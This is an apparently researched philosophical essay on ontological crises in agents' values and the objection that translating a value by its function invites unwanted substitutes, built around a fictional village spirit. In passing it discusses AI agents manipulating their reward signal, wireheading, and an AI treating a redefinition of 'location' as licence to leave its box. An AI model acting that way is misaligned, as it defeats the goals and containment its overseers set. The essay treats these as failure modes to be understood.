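# The substitutability objection: keeping a value by its function, and the experience machine

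## Background: when a valued thing turns out not to exist

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values refer to things that its new picture of the world does not contain. The agent may be a person who has cared for years about something that never existed, or a machine whose goal is defined in terms of objects that do not appear in a better theory of physics. One proposal for resolving such a crisis is to work out what the missing thing did, find something else that does it, and value that instead. The substitutability objection is an argument against this proposal.

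### World models and what values refer to

An agent's world model, or ontology, is the set of things and relations it uses to represent the world. A small child's may include parents, a dog and a monster under the bed. The child uses the model to predict (the dog comes when it hears its bowl) and to evaluate. The child's wish for the dog to be well refers to an item in the model, and it couldn't be stated in a model without dogs.

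Agents infer most of these items rather than observing them directly. For example, the eyes take in light, and the mind infers a tree to explain it. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity in a model a latent variable, and Wentworth (2020) argued in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are mostly about latent variables. People care about how things are, whatever they believe about them. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and that hope is about the friend even if the person never finds out. But some of the things people care about may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what the person wants.

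The word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. An alien with quite different concepts could notice this pattern, because examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is the task of working out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the items in an agent's model. He thought that probably nothing in the world corresponds to ghosts.

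### Crises in artificial agents

The term "ontological crisis" comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), a paper about what happens to a machine's goal when the machine learns. In de Blanc's set-up, a programmer writes the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. The states are those described by the agent's model, so if O₀ is the set of states in the old model, the utility function U gives each member of O₀ a real number.

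An agent that can never revise its model will not be very powerful, so the programmer lets it learn. It eventually adopts a better model with a different set of states, O₁, but U assigns no number to any of these states. The agent can now predict the results of its actions better than before, but it cannot rank them until it translates U into the new terms.

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that uses a classical model of physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by how atoms move, so its goal is also defined in terms of atoms. Its designers then replace the classical model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so it is no longer obvious which states the agent should prefer.

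Defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensory input avoids this problem, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever model the agent adopts. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind, since it always tries to maximize the values in a reward channel. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, for which a reward signal is only a proxy, and because the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. He preferred goals that refer to things outside the agent, accepted the crises that come with them, and sketched a way of matching the new model's states to the old model's. He ended by saying that humans face ontological crises too, and that someone should find out how they deal with them.

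### Crises in people

*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, took up the human case. It starts with a household robot that collects spare change. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects with shapes and colours, and its utility function takes a list of such objects as input. A prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The utility function then receives particles instead of coins and returns an error, and the robot crashes.

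According to Dai, people are much like the robot before the prank. Their everyday models treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic ingredients of the world, and treat pain like a label attached to a person. Physics contains no such labels. People keep functioning when they learn this because they never really swap models. They keep the old one and add rules for when to consult physics. Dai thought this rather clever, but doubted that it would still work in a future where, say, many copies of one mind exist at once. He also did not rule out that some crises have no good resolution. Evolution put human world models together piecemeal, and any way of transferring values out of them may look arbitrary.

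People disagree about whether losing faith in a god counts as an ontological crisis. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the term gives it as the clear human example, because goals that came from a particular view of life become obsolete, perhaps even nonsensical, and the person has to rebuild their preferences to suit the new view. Dai was unconvinced, arguing that a world of gods, self, other people and dumb matter is not very different from the same world with the number of gods set to zero. Dai considered this change tiny compared with the jump to a world made of particles.

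This seems right as a measure of how much of the model changes, but a great deal of value can depend on a small part of a model. One commenter on Dai's post imagined someone who ranks the displeasure of the gods above every other bad thing, so that nothing else ever decides their choices. If that person stops believing in the gods, only the considerations they used to ignore are left to decide their choices.

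Another commenter distinguished things that are not fundamental from things that are not real. Coins and pains are real, but physics explains them in terms of something else, so a value that refers to them can in principle be restated in terms of what they consist of. A value that refers to a nonexistent god cannot be restated this way, because the god consists of nothing. The commenter thought this by far the harder problem. De Blanc's temperature-keeper and Dai's coin collector do not face it, because temperature and coins still exist after the change of model, and the agent's difficulty is recognising them.

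### Roles, occupants and two ways of valuing

When a valued thing turns out not to exist, the effects it had, or seemed to have, may still be real. To discuss those effects separately from the thing, we can distinguish a role from its occupant, as people do with jobs. A role is what the valued thing did, or what people believed it did, for the agent and the world around them, and an occupant is whatever fills that role. For example, the role of a club's treasurer is to keep the accounts, pay the bills and report to the members, and Ruth is its occupant this year. One role can have many possible occupants. If Ruth moves away, the club can fill the role by electing somebody else, though it will still have lost Ruth.

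According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalism in the philosophy of mind is the doctrine that what makes a state a pain or a belief is the role it plays, whatever it consists of. Similarly, physically very different things can all be hearts, as long as they circulate blood in a living organism. Functionalists disagree about whether "pain" names the property of having some state that plays the role, or the particular state that plays it. Talk about values has a similar ambiguity. A member who says "I value our treasurer" may be glad that someone competent does the job, or may be fond of Ruth, the person who does it.

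A role can also turn out to be empty. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrated this with a detective who reconstructs a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired, that X was once the victim's partner in the gold fields, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. His listeners know nothing about X, Y and Z except what he tells them, so his story in effect defines three roles. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, they have learnt who X, Y and Z are. If no three people did anything of the kind, the letters name nobody. Lewis was inclined to say the same if two different trios fitted the story, because a role with two occupants has no unique occupant. But if the detective is wrong only about the minute at which Y went up to the attic, the letters name the people who come nearest to fitting the story, provided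 they come near enough. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, said the same of colours, where something that fills the role imperfectly may still deserve the name.

The other distinction is between final and instrumental value. A thing has final value for someone who values it for its own sake, and instrumental value for someone who values it as a means to something else. Ruth has instrumental value to the club as a bookkeeper and final value to her friends.

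Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warned against confusing the contrast between final and instrumental value with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, use "intrinsic value" in G. E. Moore's sense, for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. Korsgaard and other philosophers hold that a thing can have final value without being intrinsically valuable. If they are right, a person can value something for its own sake partly because of where it is and who it belongs to.

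### The spirit of the spring

Imagine a village that draws its water from a single spring and believes that a spirit lives there. The villagers value the spirit's favour for its own sake, as people value a friend's good opinion, though they also believe that a contented spirit sends good water. Because they believe dirt offends the spirit, nobody washes clothes or waters animals in the pool. People in trouble go and tell the spirit about it, and come home calmer. Once a year the whole village meets at the spring to honour the spirit. Then the villagers learn, beyond reasonable doubt, that the spirit never existed.

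The change is small by Dai's measure, since the new world model keeps the spring and the neighbours and loses only the spirit. But the spirit does not exist, so there is nothing in physics that the value could be restated in terms of. Lewis's allowance for near misses does not seem to help either. A villager might say that the spirit was really the gravel that filters the water, since the gravel does one of the things the old stories credit to the spirit. The gravel still would not satisfy the value, because the villagers wanted someone to be pleased with them and gravel cannot be pleased.

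The belief in the spirit, not the spirit itself, kept the water clean, calmed people and brought them together once a year. "What the spirit did" is shorthand for these effects and for the other things the villagers wrongly attributed to the spirit. A role can include both.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, discussed a similar case. He began with a doubt about Wentworth's ghosts: if there are none, then none of them is unhappy, so there may seem to be no problem. (Likewise, the villagers can no longer offend anyone.) To show the problem, Demski supposed a community in which almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and in which this aim supports much of the rest of morality, including honesty, diligence and not murdering one's relatives. On learning that there are no ghosts, its members might drop the explanations and keep their other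 values as intact as they can. They might drop every value that they used to explain by ghosts, leaving only physical pleasure, beauty and some non-ceremonial dancing. Or they might keep some values and drop others, trying to tell what they would have come to value anyway from what the belief in ghosts had warped.

A commenter on Demski's post thought the worry was overdone, because only a few of a person's values depend on ghosts and the others, such as protecting one's family, carry on as before. That is a fair reply for much of village life. People who do not want to fall ill have a reason to keep animals out of the drinking water whether or not the spirit exists. But Demski was concerned with people for whom the belief is so central that they would not trust their first reaction to losing it, and would want to think hard about which reaction was a good one. The reply also does not address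 the spirit's favour, which the villagers wanted as an end and for which nothing that remains is an obvious replacement.

Suppose, then, that the village finds other ways to keep its water clean, comfort people in trouble and bring everyone together once a year. According to the substitutability objection, anyone who says the village has kept its value because something still fills the spirit's role must accept every substitute that fills that role. The villagers themselves would reject some of these substitutes, such as a simulated experience of the spirit's favour.

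## Keeping a value by keeping what it did

If the villagers come to value whatever now fills the spirit's role, we can call their approach function-based translation. Several proposals for resolving an ontological crisis rely on this approach to very different degrees. The substitutability objection threatens a proposal only to the extent that the proposal uses a thing's role to decide what inherits its value.

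### Matching the structure of two models

De Blanc's method keeps the old utility function U unchanged and searches for a function φ that maps each state of the new model O₁ to the most similar state of the old model O₀. A new state s then gets the value U(φ(s)). If s resembles several old states, φ gives each of them a probability, and the value of s is the average of their utilities weighted by those probabilities.

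The names of the states make no difference to how well they match. In de Blanc's models the agent acts, the world moves to some hidden state, and the agent senses something that depends on that state. A good φ lets either model simulate the other. To simulate the new model's prediction for an action x, the agent translates its present state into old terms with φ, applies the old model's rule for that action, T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with a second function, φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model's own rule, T₁ˣ, gives (reading from right to left):

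φ⁻¹ ∘ T₀ˣ ∘ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The same should hold in the other direction, and the agent should expect similar sensations in matching states. De Blanc measured the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and added them up. A program then adjusted φ and φ⁻¹ step by step to make the total as small as it could.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the middle square about evenly between the old second and third.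 So the goal carries over to the fifth square, and the other squares are worth nothing.

Most people would expect this answer. De Blanc allowed that, at a stretch, the agent might stop one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it thought. Whether that would be silly depends on why the programmer wanted the agent at the right end. If the programmer wanted it to guard a door beside the fourth square, it should stop there. But φ cannot reflect that reason, because neither model contains it.

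Structure in this sense is still quite close to what functionalists call a role. In these models, states differ only in what brings them about, what they lead to and what the agent senses in them. In a very simple model of the village, washing clothes in the pool offends the spirit, and an offended spirit sends foul water. In the new model, washing clothes dirties the pool, and a dirty pool gives foul water. The two models have the same structure, so de Blanc's method would match "the spirit is content" with "the pool is clean". The villagers would end up valuing a clean pool exactly as much as they used to value the spirit's favour, and they would have this substitute without anyone having considered what the favour meant to them.

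If the old model included more of the spirit's supposed thoughts and moods, the match would be worse, but the program would still return the best one it could find. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when a good translation is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable accounts for everything the two observables have in common, so once you know its value, you learn nothing more about one observable by looking at the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever such variable he uses, exactly when each observable alone is enough to determine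 hers.

If each observable determines Alice's variable, then her variable is part of what the observables have in common, and Bob's variable has to carry all of that. Conversely, Bob is free to use one of the observables as his variable, and the translation would fail if that observable didn't determine Alice's variable. A version of the result also holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

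Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated parts of the gas have the same temperature, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about the particles in one part by examining those in the other. This helps de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, because any new model that makes the same predictions about the two parts, and accounts for what they have in common, will contain the temperature in some form.

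It helps the villagers less. Suppose they could tell the spirit's mood equally well from the morning's water or the evening's, and the mood explained everything the two had in common. A chemist who made the same predictions about the water would have some variable that determined the mood, such as the amount of dirt in the pool. The chemist's model would preserve all the information in "the spirit is content", but no one in the model would be pleased.

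*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also defines translation by its structure, without reference to purposes. In this paper, an ontology translation is a linear function that converts the features in one model's description of events into the features in another's.

### Finding out what the thing consists of

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI safety and related subjects, starts from a discovery about what a valued thing is made of. Yudkowsky imagines that humans value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Picturing particles bumping into each other gives nobody a warm feeling, so some people conclude that heat doesn't exist and despair.

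According to Yudkowsky, these people have mistaken a value judgement for a discovery. Science has shown that heat consists of moving particles. Their despair also depends on the claim that heat is worth having only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe, which science has not shown. People's feelings are attached to a built-in picture of the world in which warmth is simple, and there was never any reason to expect physics to match that picture.

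His rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y takes X's place in the utility function. Someone who thought a warm summer was better than a cold winter should still think so. People who cannot rewire their emotions can at least make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they picture fast-moving particles.

Yudkowsky does not claim that consistency requires any of this. Someone who had completely stopped caring about warmth would also be consistent, and no argument would persuade them to start again. He is addressing people who are still confused and have not settled on either attitude, and he thinks it would not be very sensible for them to end up valuing nothing.

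What heat does matters here only as evidence of what heat is. Heat melts ice and flows from hotter things to colder ones. Moving particles would do both, since fast molecules can break the bonds that hold ice together and can pass on their speed when they collide. This helps people see that heat could be moving particles. Since heat is moving particles, anyone who wanted heat still has it, and not, as Yudkowsky puts it, "a consolation prize". The substitutability objection doesn't apply here, because the particles are not a substitute for heat.

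Composition gives a less clear answer when one word covers several different things. Suppose people had treated the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper as the same thing, and valued both as warmth. By default, both would keep their value after people learnt that they are physically different, but the discovery might change how people feel about one of them.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, discusses a related difficulty with pain. Two people with the same burn may have different patterns of brain activity, and we would want a machine to recognise that both are in pain. A full description of each brain might not show what they have in common. A functionalist would say that the two states share a role, so function can matter even for things that certainly exist. But here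 function only helps the machine to recognise pain, and nobody is offering the machine a substitute to care about.

### When there was never anything there

The spirit isn't made of anything, so we can't keep a value placed on it by looking at what it is made of. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, based on the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone accepted this theory and came to believe caloric was what made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, and care about that, but this would be absurd. They had good feelings about warmth before they had a theory of it, so they can instead give up the theory and attach the feelings to moving particles.

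Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to people who believe that goodness is whatever God wants, then lose their faith. They can despair because nothing can replace God. They can take their morality from the nearest thing to God they can find. Or they can return to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory, and work out how those feelings apply to the world as they now understand it. Each of these positions is consistent. But he thinks someone still undecided would probably find the third most appealing, because the theory depended on a factual mistake, and keeping it would require a more strained reinterpretation than keeping the feelings would.

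Looking for the nearest thing to God requires a standard of nearness. A wise adviser, a powerful king and the settled opinion of a community are each like God in some way. A former believer who chooses the adviser because the adviser can tell people what is right is using function-based translation, which selects a replacement by its role. Another former believer could fairly object that an adviser is not what they worshipped.

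Sometimes there are no earlier feelings to go back to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who have a built-in sense that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right, and that she knows everything. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't, they might decide that a queen's commands count as long as she knows a lot, much as Lewis allows for things that fill a role imperfectly. Or they might try to build a superintelligent queen who knows as much as possible, which would put a new occupant in the old role.

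Going back to earlier feelings also relies on function, though less obviously. The feelings need something to attach to, and in the case of warmth physics supplied it. Physics supplies nothing for a former believer's feeling that someone is watching over them. They might attach it to their family, or to a community that looks after its members, but they would be choosing these for what they do. (Yudkowsky's guide is to ask what you would have come to value if you had always known the truth.)

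Going back can also lose a great deal. Many of people's most prized values are explicit principles that no baby is born with, such as the principle that all sapient beings should have rights. Yudkowsky points out that people may have arrived at this principle partly through the belief that God created all souls equal, and that Christian theology was important in the growth of opposition to slavery. Someone who threw out everything they had learnt since adopting a false belief might throw this principle out too. He leaves open which principles to keep. The villagers would also find his advice hard to apply because anyone who heard about the spirit as a small child may have no idea what they felt before.

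### Working out what the thing did for the valuer

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) made function part of the definition of a value. He drew on reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to collect rewards. In this field, the reward is what an agent receives at a given moment, and the value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. An agent learns faster if it has a single concept for situations that offer similar rewards.

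As evidence that learning can produce concepts of this kind, Sotala cites a program by the AI company DeepMind that taught itself to play Atari games. When researchers examined how it represented *Space Invaders*, they found that it placed some situations close together because they had similar values, even though they looked different on screen. It also placed similar-looking situations far apart if their values differed.

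Sotala proposed that human values are concepts of the same sort. They cover situations in which people have received rewards, and people come to value those situations for their own sake. He called this a preliminary definition and acknowledged that the theory was not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

One of Sotala's arguments for it is that people cannot work out what to do when the world changes from a list of preferences without the reasons behind them. His example comes from American property law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, up to an indefinite height. This was harmless until people invented the aeroplane. Congress then made the upper air a public highway, and the Supreme Court supported this in 1946. Sotala suggested that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost very little and it made air travel possible. A machine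 given only the landowners' preference for indefinite ownership, without their reasons for it, could not have reached that conclusion.

The details of the case support him better than his summary does. The landowners had a house and a chicken farm beside an airport near Greensboro, North Carolina. Military planes came in to land 83 feet above the ground, which was 67 feet above the house. About 150 chickens died after flying into the walls in fright, and the owners had to give up the business. The U.S. Supreme Court declared that the old doctrine of ownership without limit "has no place in the modern world", and then agreed with the owners that the government had taken some of their property. (It sent the case back to the lower court, which had not described precisely what the government had taken.)

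The Court reasoned that without control of the air just above the ground, landowners could not build, plant trees or put up fences. It therefore held that landowners own at least as much of the air as they can occupy or use in connection with the land, even if they have built nothing there. Flights over private land count as a taking if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with its use. The Court identified what control of the air allowed landowners to do, and protected as much control as they needed to do it.

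The case is an imperfect example of translating a value, however. The Court also considered everyone else's interests, and worried that if landowners owned all the air above their land, every transcontinental flight would lead to countless lawsuits. And the owners had not discovered that something they valued didn't exist. Their farm and the air above it were still there, and the dispute was about where their rights ended.

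In 2015 Sotala had suggested a similar rule for machines. He imagined an AI trained to stay inside a box that then learns quantum mechanics, in which location is not a fundamental or well-defined concept. The AI should not conclude that it may leave. A physicist who learns quantum mechanics still doesn't think it is safe to jump out of a sixth-floor window, since redefining "location" would not make the fall less harmful. Under Sotala's rule, the AI should reclassify its old concepts in whichever way produces the most reward, with reward defined over the old model.

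He had no rigorous version of this rule. He also required the rewards to depend on the AI's model of the world enough to prevent wireheading, in which an agent gets its reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track. The AI should regard escaping from the box by redefinition as fooling itself.

The rule also needs rewards that still make sense after the change. The AI can still check whether it is inside the box in the everyday sense, because its old model remains a good approximation, but the villagers cannot check whether the spirit is pleased. If the spirit's favour is itself the reward, no way of reclassifying their concepts produces any of it, so the rule gives them no basis for choosing one. But if they came to value the favour because it went with good water, comfort and company, the rule points them to whatever provides those things now.

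Under Sotala's own theory, the villagers have some reason to resist this. He distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal when the original reward no longer comes with them, from intrinsic values, which stay appealing without it. If the spirit's favour had become an intrinsic value, the villagers could have all the water, comfort and company they wanted and still miss that favour.

### The machine that hunts witches

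In another of Pärnpuu's examples, the object of a goal disappears entirely. Suppose people in the Middle Ages, who often blamed witches for disease, had built an intelligent machine to get rid of disease. They gave it the goal of eradicating as many witches as possible and measured its success by the level of disease in the world. It killed people it took for witches until it noticed that this made no difference to the level of disease.

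Pärnpuu found it hard to justify the seemingly obvious next step, that the machine should turn to germs. When a machine's model changes from atoms to smaller particles, some law usually connects the old category with the new one. No such law connects witches with bacteria. Pärnpuu compared the problem to the hardest cases in the philosophy of science, in which the concepts of two theories have no logical connection.

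If we look at roles instead, it is easy to connect witches to germs. Bacteria and viruses cause disease, as people thought witches did, and killing them lowers the number by which the machine measures its success. The machine can work this out only because its builders gave it that measure separately from the goal. A machine whose only goal was that there be no witches would have no reason to kill germs, and might reasonably regard its goal as already achieved.

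Function-based translation is harder for the villagers than for the machine with the measure, because nobody ever wrote down what the spirit's favour was for, and the villagers would have denied that it was for anything. They have to reconstruct the favour's role from their own history and decide which parts of that role mattered.

### Goals that recommend the same behaviour

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest a way to decide whether two goals are equivalent. They think that goals, like sentences, can differ in form and still mean the same thing. On their account, a goal's meaning is the order in which it ranks possible ways of behaving. The goals of eating out less and cooking at home more differ in wording, but they rank a person's options in much the same way. Cooking at home more may be the better goal for planning, because it is easier to think of a dish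 to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

Small changes to a goal can alter its meaning in this sense. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, adds the goal of beating the previous day's time. Unless the runner also minds getting slower, the best plan is to keep alternating between improving and slipping back. Changes to a world model can leave the ranking unchanged. For example, a driver who leaves the bike paths out of a mental map will choose the same route.

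Abel and Ho do not discuss values whose objects turn out not to exist, but their test is easy to extend to them. The village's old goal was to please the spirit. Its new goal might be to keep the pool clean, comfort people in trouble and meet once a year. We have to compare the old goal under the old beliefs with the new goal under the new beliefs, because without a spirit the old goal no longer favours one behaviour over another. If both rank the villagers' behaviour in the same order, the test counts them as one goal. A villager might reply that they did those things for the spirit, and that doing them for another reason is not the same. The test does not capture that difference, because the ranking covers only what people do, not whom they do it for.

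The table lists what each proposal holds fixed, and what it would offer the villagers.

| Proposal | What it holds fixed | Reliance on function | What the villagers would value |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Blanc: matching states | The pattern of actions, states and sensations | Partial: a state's place in the pattern is a kind of role, but purposes do not count | Whatever state of the pool best matches "the spirit is content" |
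| Wentworth and Lorell: natural latents | Information that separate observations share | None | Nothing in particular; the result only covers what they could still describe |
| Arbital: heat and particles | What the thing consists of | Only as evidence of what the thing is | Nothing, because the spirit consists of nothing |
| Arbital: the nearest thing to God | The explicit theory | High, if nearness means doing the same job | Perhaps the approval of a respected elder |
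| Arbital: going back | Feelings that came before the theory | Some, in choosing what the feelings attach to | Perhaps the water itself, or one another's good opinion |
| Sotala: reclassifying by reward | The rewards that made the concept valuable | Full | Whatever now brings good water, comfort and company |
| Pärnpuu: the witch-hunting machine, if it turns to germs | A separate measure of success | Full | Whatever improves the measure, if they had one |
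| Abel and Ho: ranking behaviour | The order in which a goal ranks ways of behaving | Full, with the role understood as guiding behaviour | Any goal that would have them behave as before |

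## The substitutability argument, premise by premise

The substitutability objection applies fully to proposals in which a thing's role alone determines what inherits its value. The argument for the objection uses five disputable premises and one line of algebra.

### Same role, same value

Let r(x) be what x does, written as a list of effects. A purely function-based translation gives each candidate y in the new world model the value

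V′(y) = g(r(y))

where g is a rule that turns a list of effects into a number. If y does exactly what x did, g receives the same list in both cases and has to return the same number:

r(y) = r(x) implies V′(y) = V′(x)

Conversely, if someone always gives equal value to things with the same role, we can write their values as g(r(y)), where g assigns each role the value that its occupants share. So valuing things only for their roles is the same policy as valuing all occupants of a role equally.

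The spirit never did anything, so its r(x) has to be a list the villagers draw up themselves. Anything they leave off the list makes no difference to V′.

The objection has a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, the agent is indifferent between the original and the substitute. Such indifference is often appropriate. A club that values Ruth only as a bookkeeper has no reason to prefer her to someone who keeps the books equally well. But if one of her friends were just as happy to spend the evening with a stranger who told the same jokes, we would doubt the friendship.

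In the strong version, the agent prefers the substitute, either because it costs less or because it fills the role better. An agent that counts costs will choose the y with the highest g(r(y)) − c(y), where c(y) is the cost of y, so when two things fill the role equally well, it will choose the one with the lower cost. A substitute that fills the role better than the original did scores higher, even if the two roles don't match exactly. Pointing out that no drug has precisely the effects of a friend's company therefore answers the weak version of the objection but not the strong one.

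If the original doesn't exist, the agent can't choose it, so both versions become claims about the substitutes. In one version, the agent is indifferent between a substitute the valuer would welcome and one the valuer would reject, and in the other, it prefers the one the valuer would reject.

### What the village council would choose

Some invented numbers show how this could happen in the village. Suppose the council decides that the spirit's main effect was to keep people calm. Each year it asks everyone how calm they feel and turns the answers into a score out of 10. For each plan, it estimates the score and subtracts the cost, measured in the same units.

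| Plan | Score | Cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated water and a yearly gathering | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| A sedative in untreated water | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| A falsified survey of calm | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

Treated water is safe to drink and the gathering gives people company, so most of them feel fairly calm. The sedative makes them calmer still, but the dirty water makes some of them ill. Falsifying the survey leaves everybody as they were and takes only a little ink, so by its own rule the council should do that.

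The costs are not the main reason for this result. If the treated water and the gathering were free, they would score 8, which only ties with the sedative. If all three plans were free, the falsified survey would still come first and the treated water last. To isolate the effect of cost, suppose the sedative also scored 8 before costs. The council would then be indifferent between the sedative and the treated water, as in the weak version. After counting costs, it would choose the sedative by 7 to 5.

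### Hearts, pumps and rain ceremonies

The argument has a precursor in the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel's *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959) asks whether an organ's function can explain why an animal has that organ. Hempel describes this kind of analysis as studying the role a part plays "in keeping the given system in proper working order" (quoted in McLaughlin 2009, *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science*).

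Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, sets out the reasoning that Hempel examined, which for the heart goes roughly as follows. An animal is working properly. It can work properly only if its body gets nutrients and removes waste. A beating heart would ensure this by circulating the blood. Therefore the animal has a beating heart.

The presence of a heart doesn't follow from the circulation of blood, because something else might circulate it. Assuming that only a heart can circulate blood would make the argument valid, but the assumption is false because artificial pumps can do it too. Cummins calls such substitutes functional equivalents. He concluded that "at best, one can deduce circulators from circulation".

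Biologists might instead say that animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood and so helped them survive. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that Hempel's problem also affects these historical explanations, because a function alone cannot explain why one trait became common rather than another that would have worked equally well.

The sociologist Robert Merton made a similar point about customs. He distinguished a society's need for certain functions from a need for the particular customs that now perform them. A society may need some way of bringing people together without needing the one it has. Merton thought anthropologists missed this distinction when they assumed, as they often did, that a society could not do without any of its established customs. In a passage from *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, he calls it a major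 theorem that the same function may "be diversely fulfilled by alternative items". He called these items functional alternatives, equivalents or substitutes.

In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) discussed a real case that resembles the village's. The Hopi hold ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies don't produce rain, but they may strengthen the group's identity by regularly bringing its scattered members together for a shared activity. Merton called this kind of effect a latent function because the participants neither intend it nor generally recognise it.

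He introduced the term to stop sociologists from confusing functions with motives. A list of the ceremony's latent functions would not include rain, although rain is what the participants want. A list of what the spirit did for the village could likewise include the yearly gathering but wrongly leave out the wish to please someone.

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind also accept that many things can fill one role. *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) sets out a version of the view on which being in pain is having some property or other that fills the pain role, so physically different states can fill it. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and functionalists usually welcome it because it means a creature with an unfamiliar kind of brain could be in pain.

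Substitutability is less welcome when the question is what to value. Someone who wants to be free of pain has reason to want to be free of every state that plays the same role as pain, but a person can love a friend without loving everyone who could fill that friend's role.

### The five premises

The full objection runs like this:

1. The translated value depends only on the role.
2. Other things can fill the role.
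3. Some of these things lack what the valuer cared about.
4. A capable optimizer will find these things and prefer them.
5. A translation that prefers them has not preserved the value.

An optimizer here is any process that searches many options for the one that scores highest by some criterion. The weak version of the objection, which does not require an optimizer, is only that a translation fails to preserve part of the value if it is indifferent between these things and acceptable substitutes.

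### Value from the role alone

It is hard to believe that a value should depend only on a role when the valued thing exists. Yudkowsky's rule on Arbital lets moving particles inherit the "role" of heat in the utility function, but "role" there means heat's place among the things a person values, not what heat does. The rule therefore doesn't show that he believes a value should depend only on what the valued thing does.

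A defender of function-based translation could also drop the premise and keep most of the method. The role would supply the candidates, and something else would help to choose among them, such as what they consist of, where they came from or whether they involve lying to anybody. We can write this as

V′(y) = g(r(y)) + h(y)

where h covers everything except the role. Two things with the same role can then differ in value, and the algebra no longer forces the agent to treat them alike.

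But a small h may not change the agent's choice. If the villagers give honest plans a bonus, it must exceed 4.9 for treating the water to outscore falsifying the survey. With a smaller bonus, the council still falsifies the survey. The villagers could instead rule out dishonest plans regardless of score. That would work, but then the rule would be protecting what they care about, and they would have to get it from somewhere other than the spirit's role.

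The spirit never existed, so it is made of nothing and has no history of its own, which leaves less to put into h. But the belief in it has a history. A villager might prefer meeting at the spring to an equally cheerful meeting elsewhere because their grandparents met there, and a translation can account for this preference only by giving up the premise. Sotala's rule, which reclassifies concepts by the reward they bring, nearly satisfies the premise, so the objection applies to it almost fully.

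### Other things that fill the role

Translating a value by its function requires that something else can fill the same role. If nothing else could do what the villagers thought the spirit did, they would have nothing to value in its place. So a defender can't deny this premise outright and can only try to limit how many things qualify.

Merton thought substitution had limits, which he attributed to "structural constraint". The parts of a society tend to depend on one another, so a custom that works in one place may not work in another. A weekly meeting might bring the villagers together as well as the yearly one does, but not if the herders spend the whole summer in the hills.

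Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, went further and held that a part with a function is necessary for that function. For example, as far as anyone knew, green plants could not carry out photosynthesis without chlorophyll. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he was interested in what actual living systems contain, not in everything logically possible. Artificial hearts are still a counterexample, because some actual living systems contain them.

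Cummins added that there are exceptions even without surgery. The function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, but he doesn't normally need it for this because he also has a right one. In another of his examples, a piece of stone falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic of the zodiac. Local people use its shadow to tell the time for centuries, though nobody designed it as a sundial. So a thing can fill a role even if its origin is nothing like that of the things that usually fill it.

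How many things qualify as substitutes also depends on which effects count as part of the function. Hempel did not count the sound of a heartbeat as its function, so an artificial pump can replace a heart without making the same sound. Cummins held that there is no objective way to separate a thing's real function from its other effects, and that the choice depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Someone studying the body's sounds could treat making sound as the heart's function.

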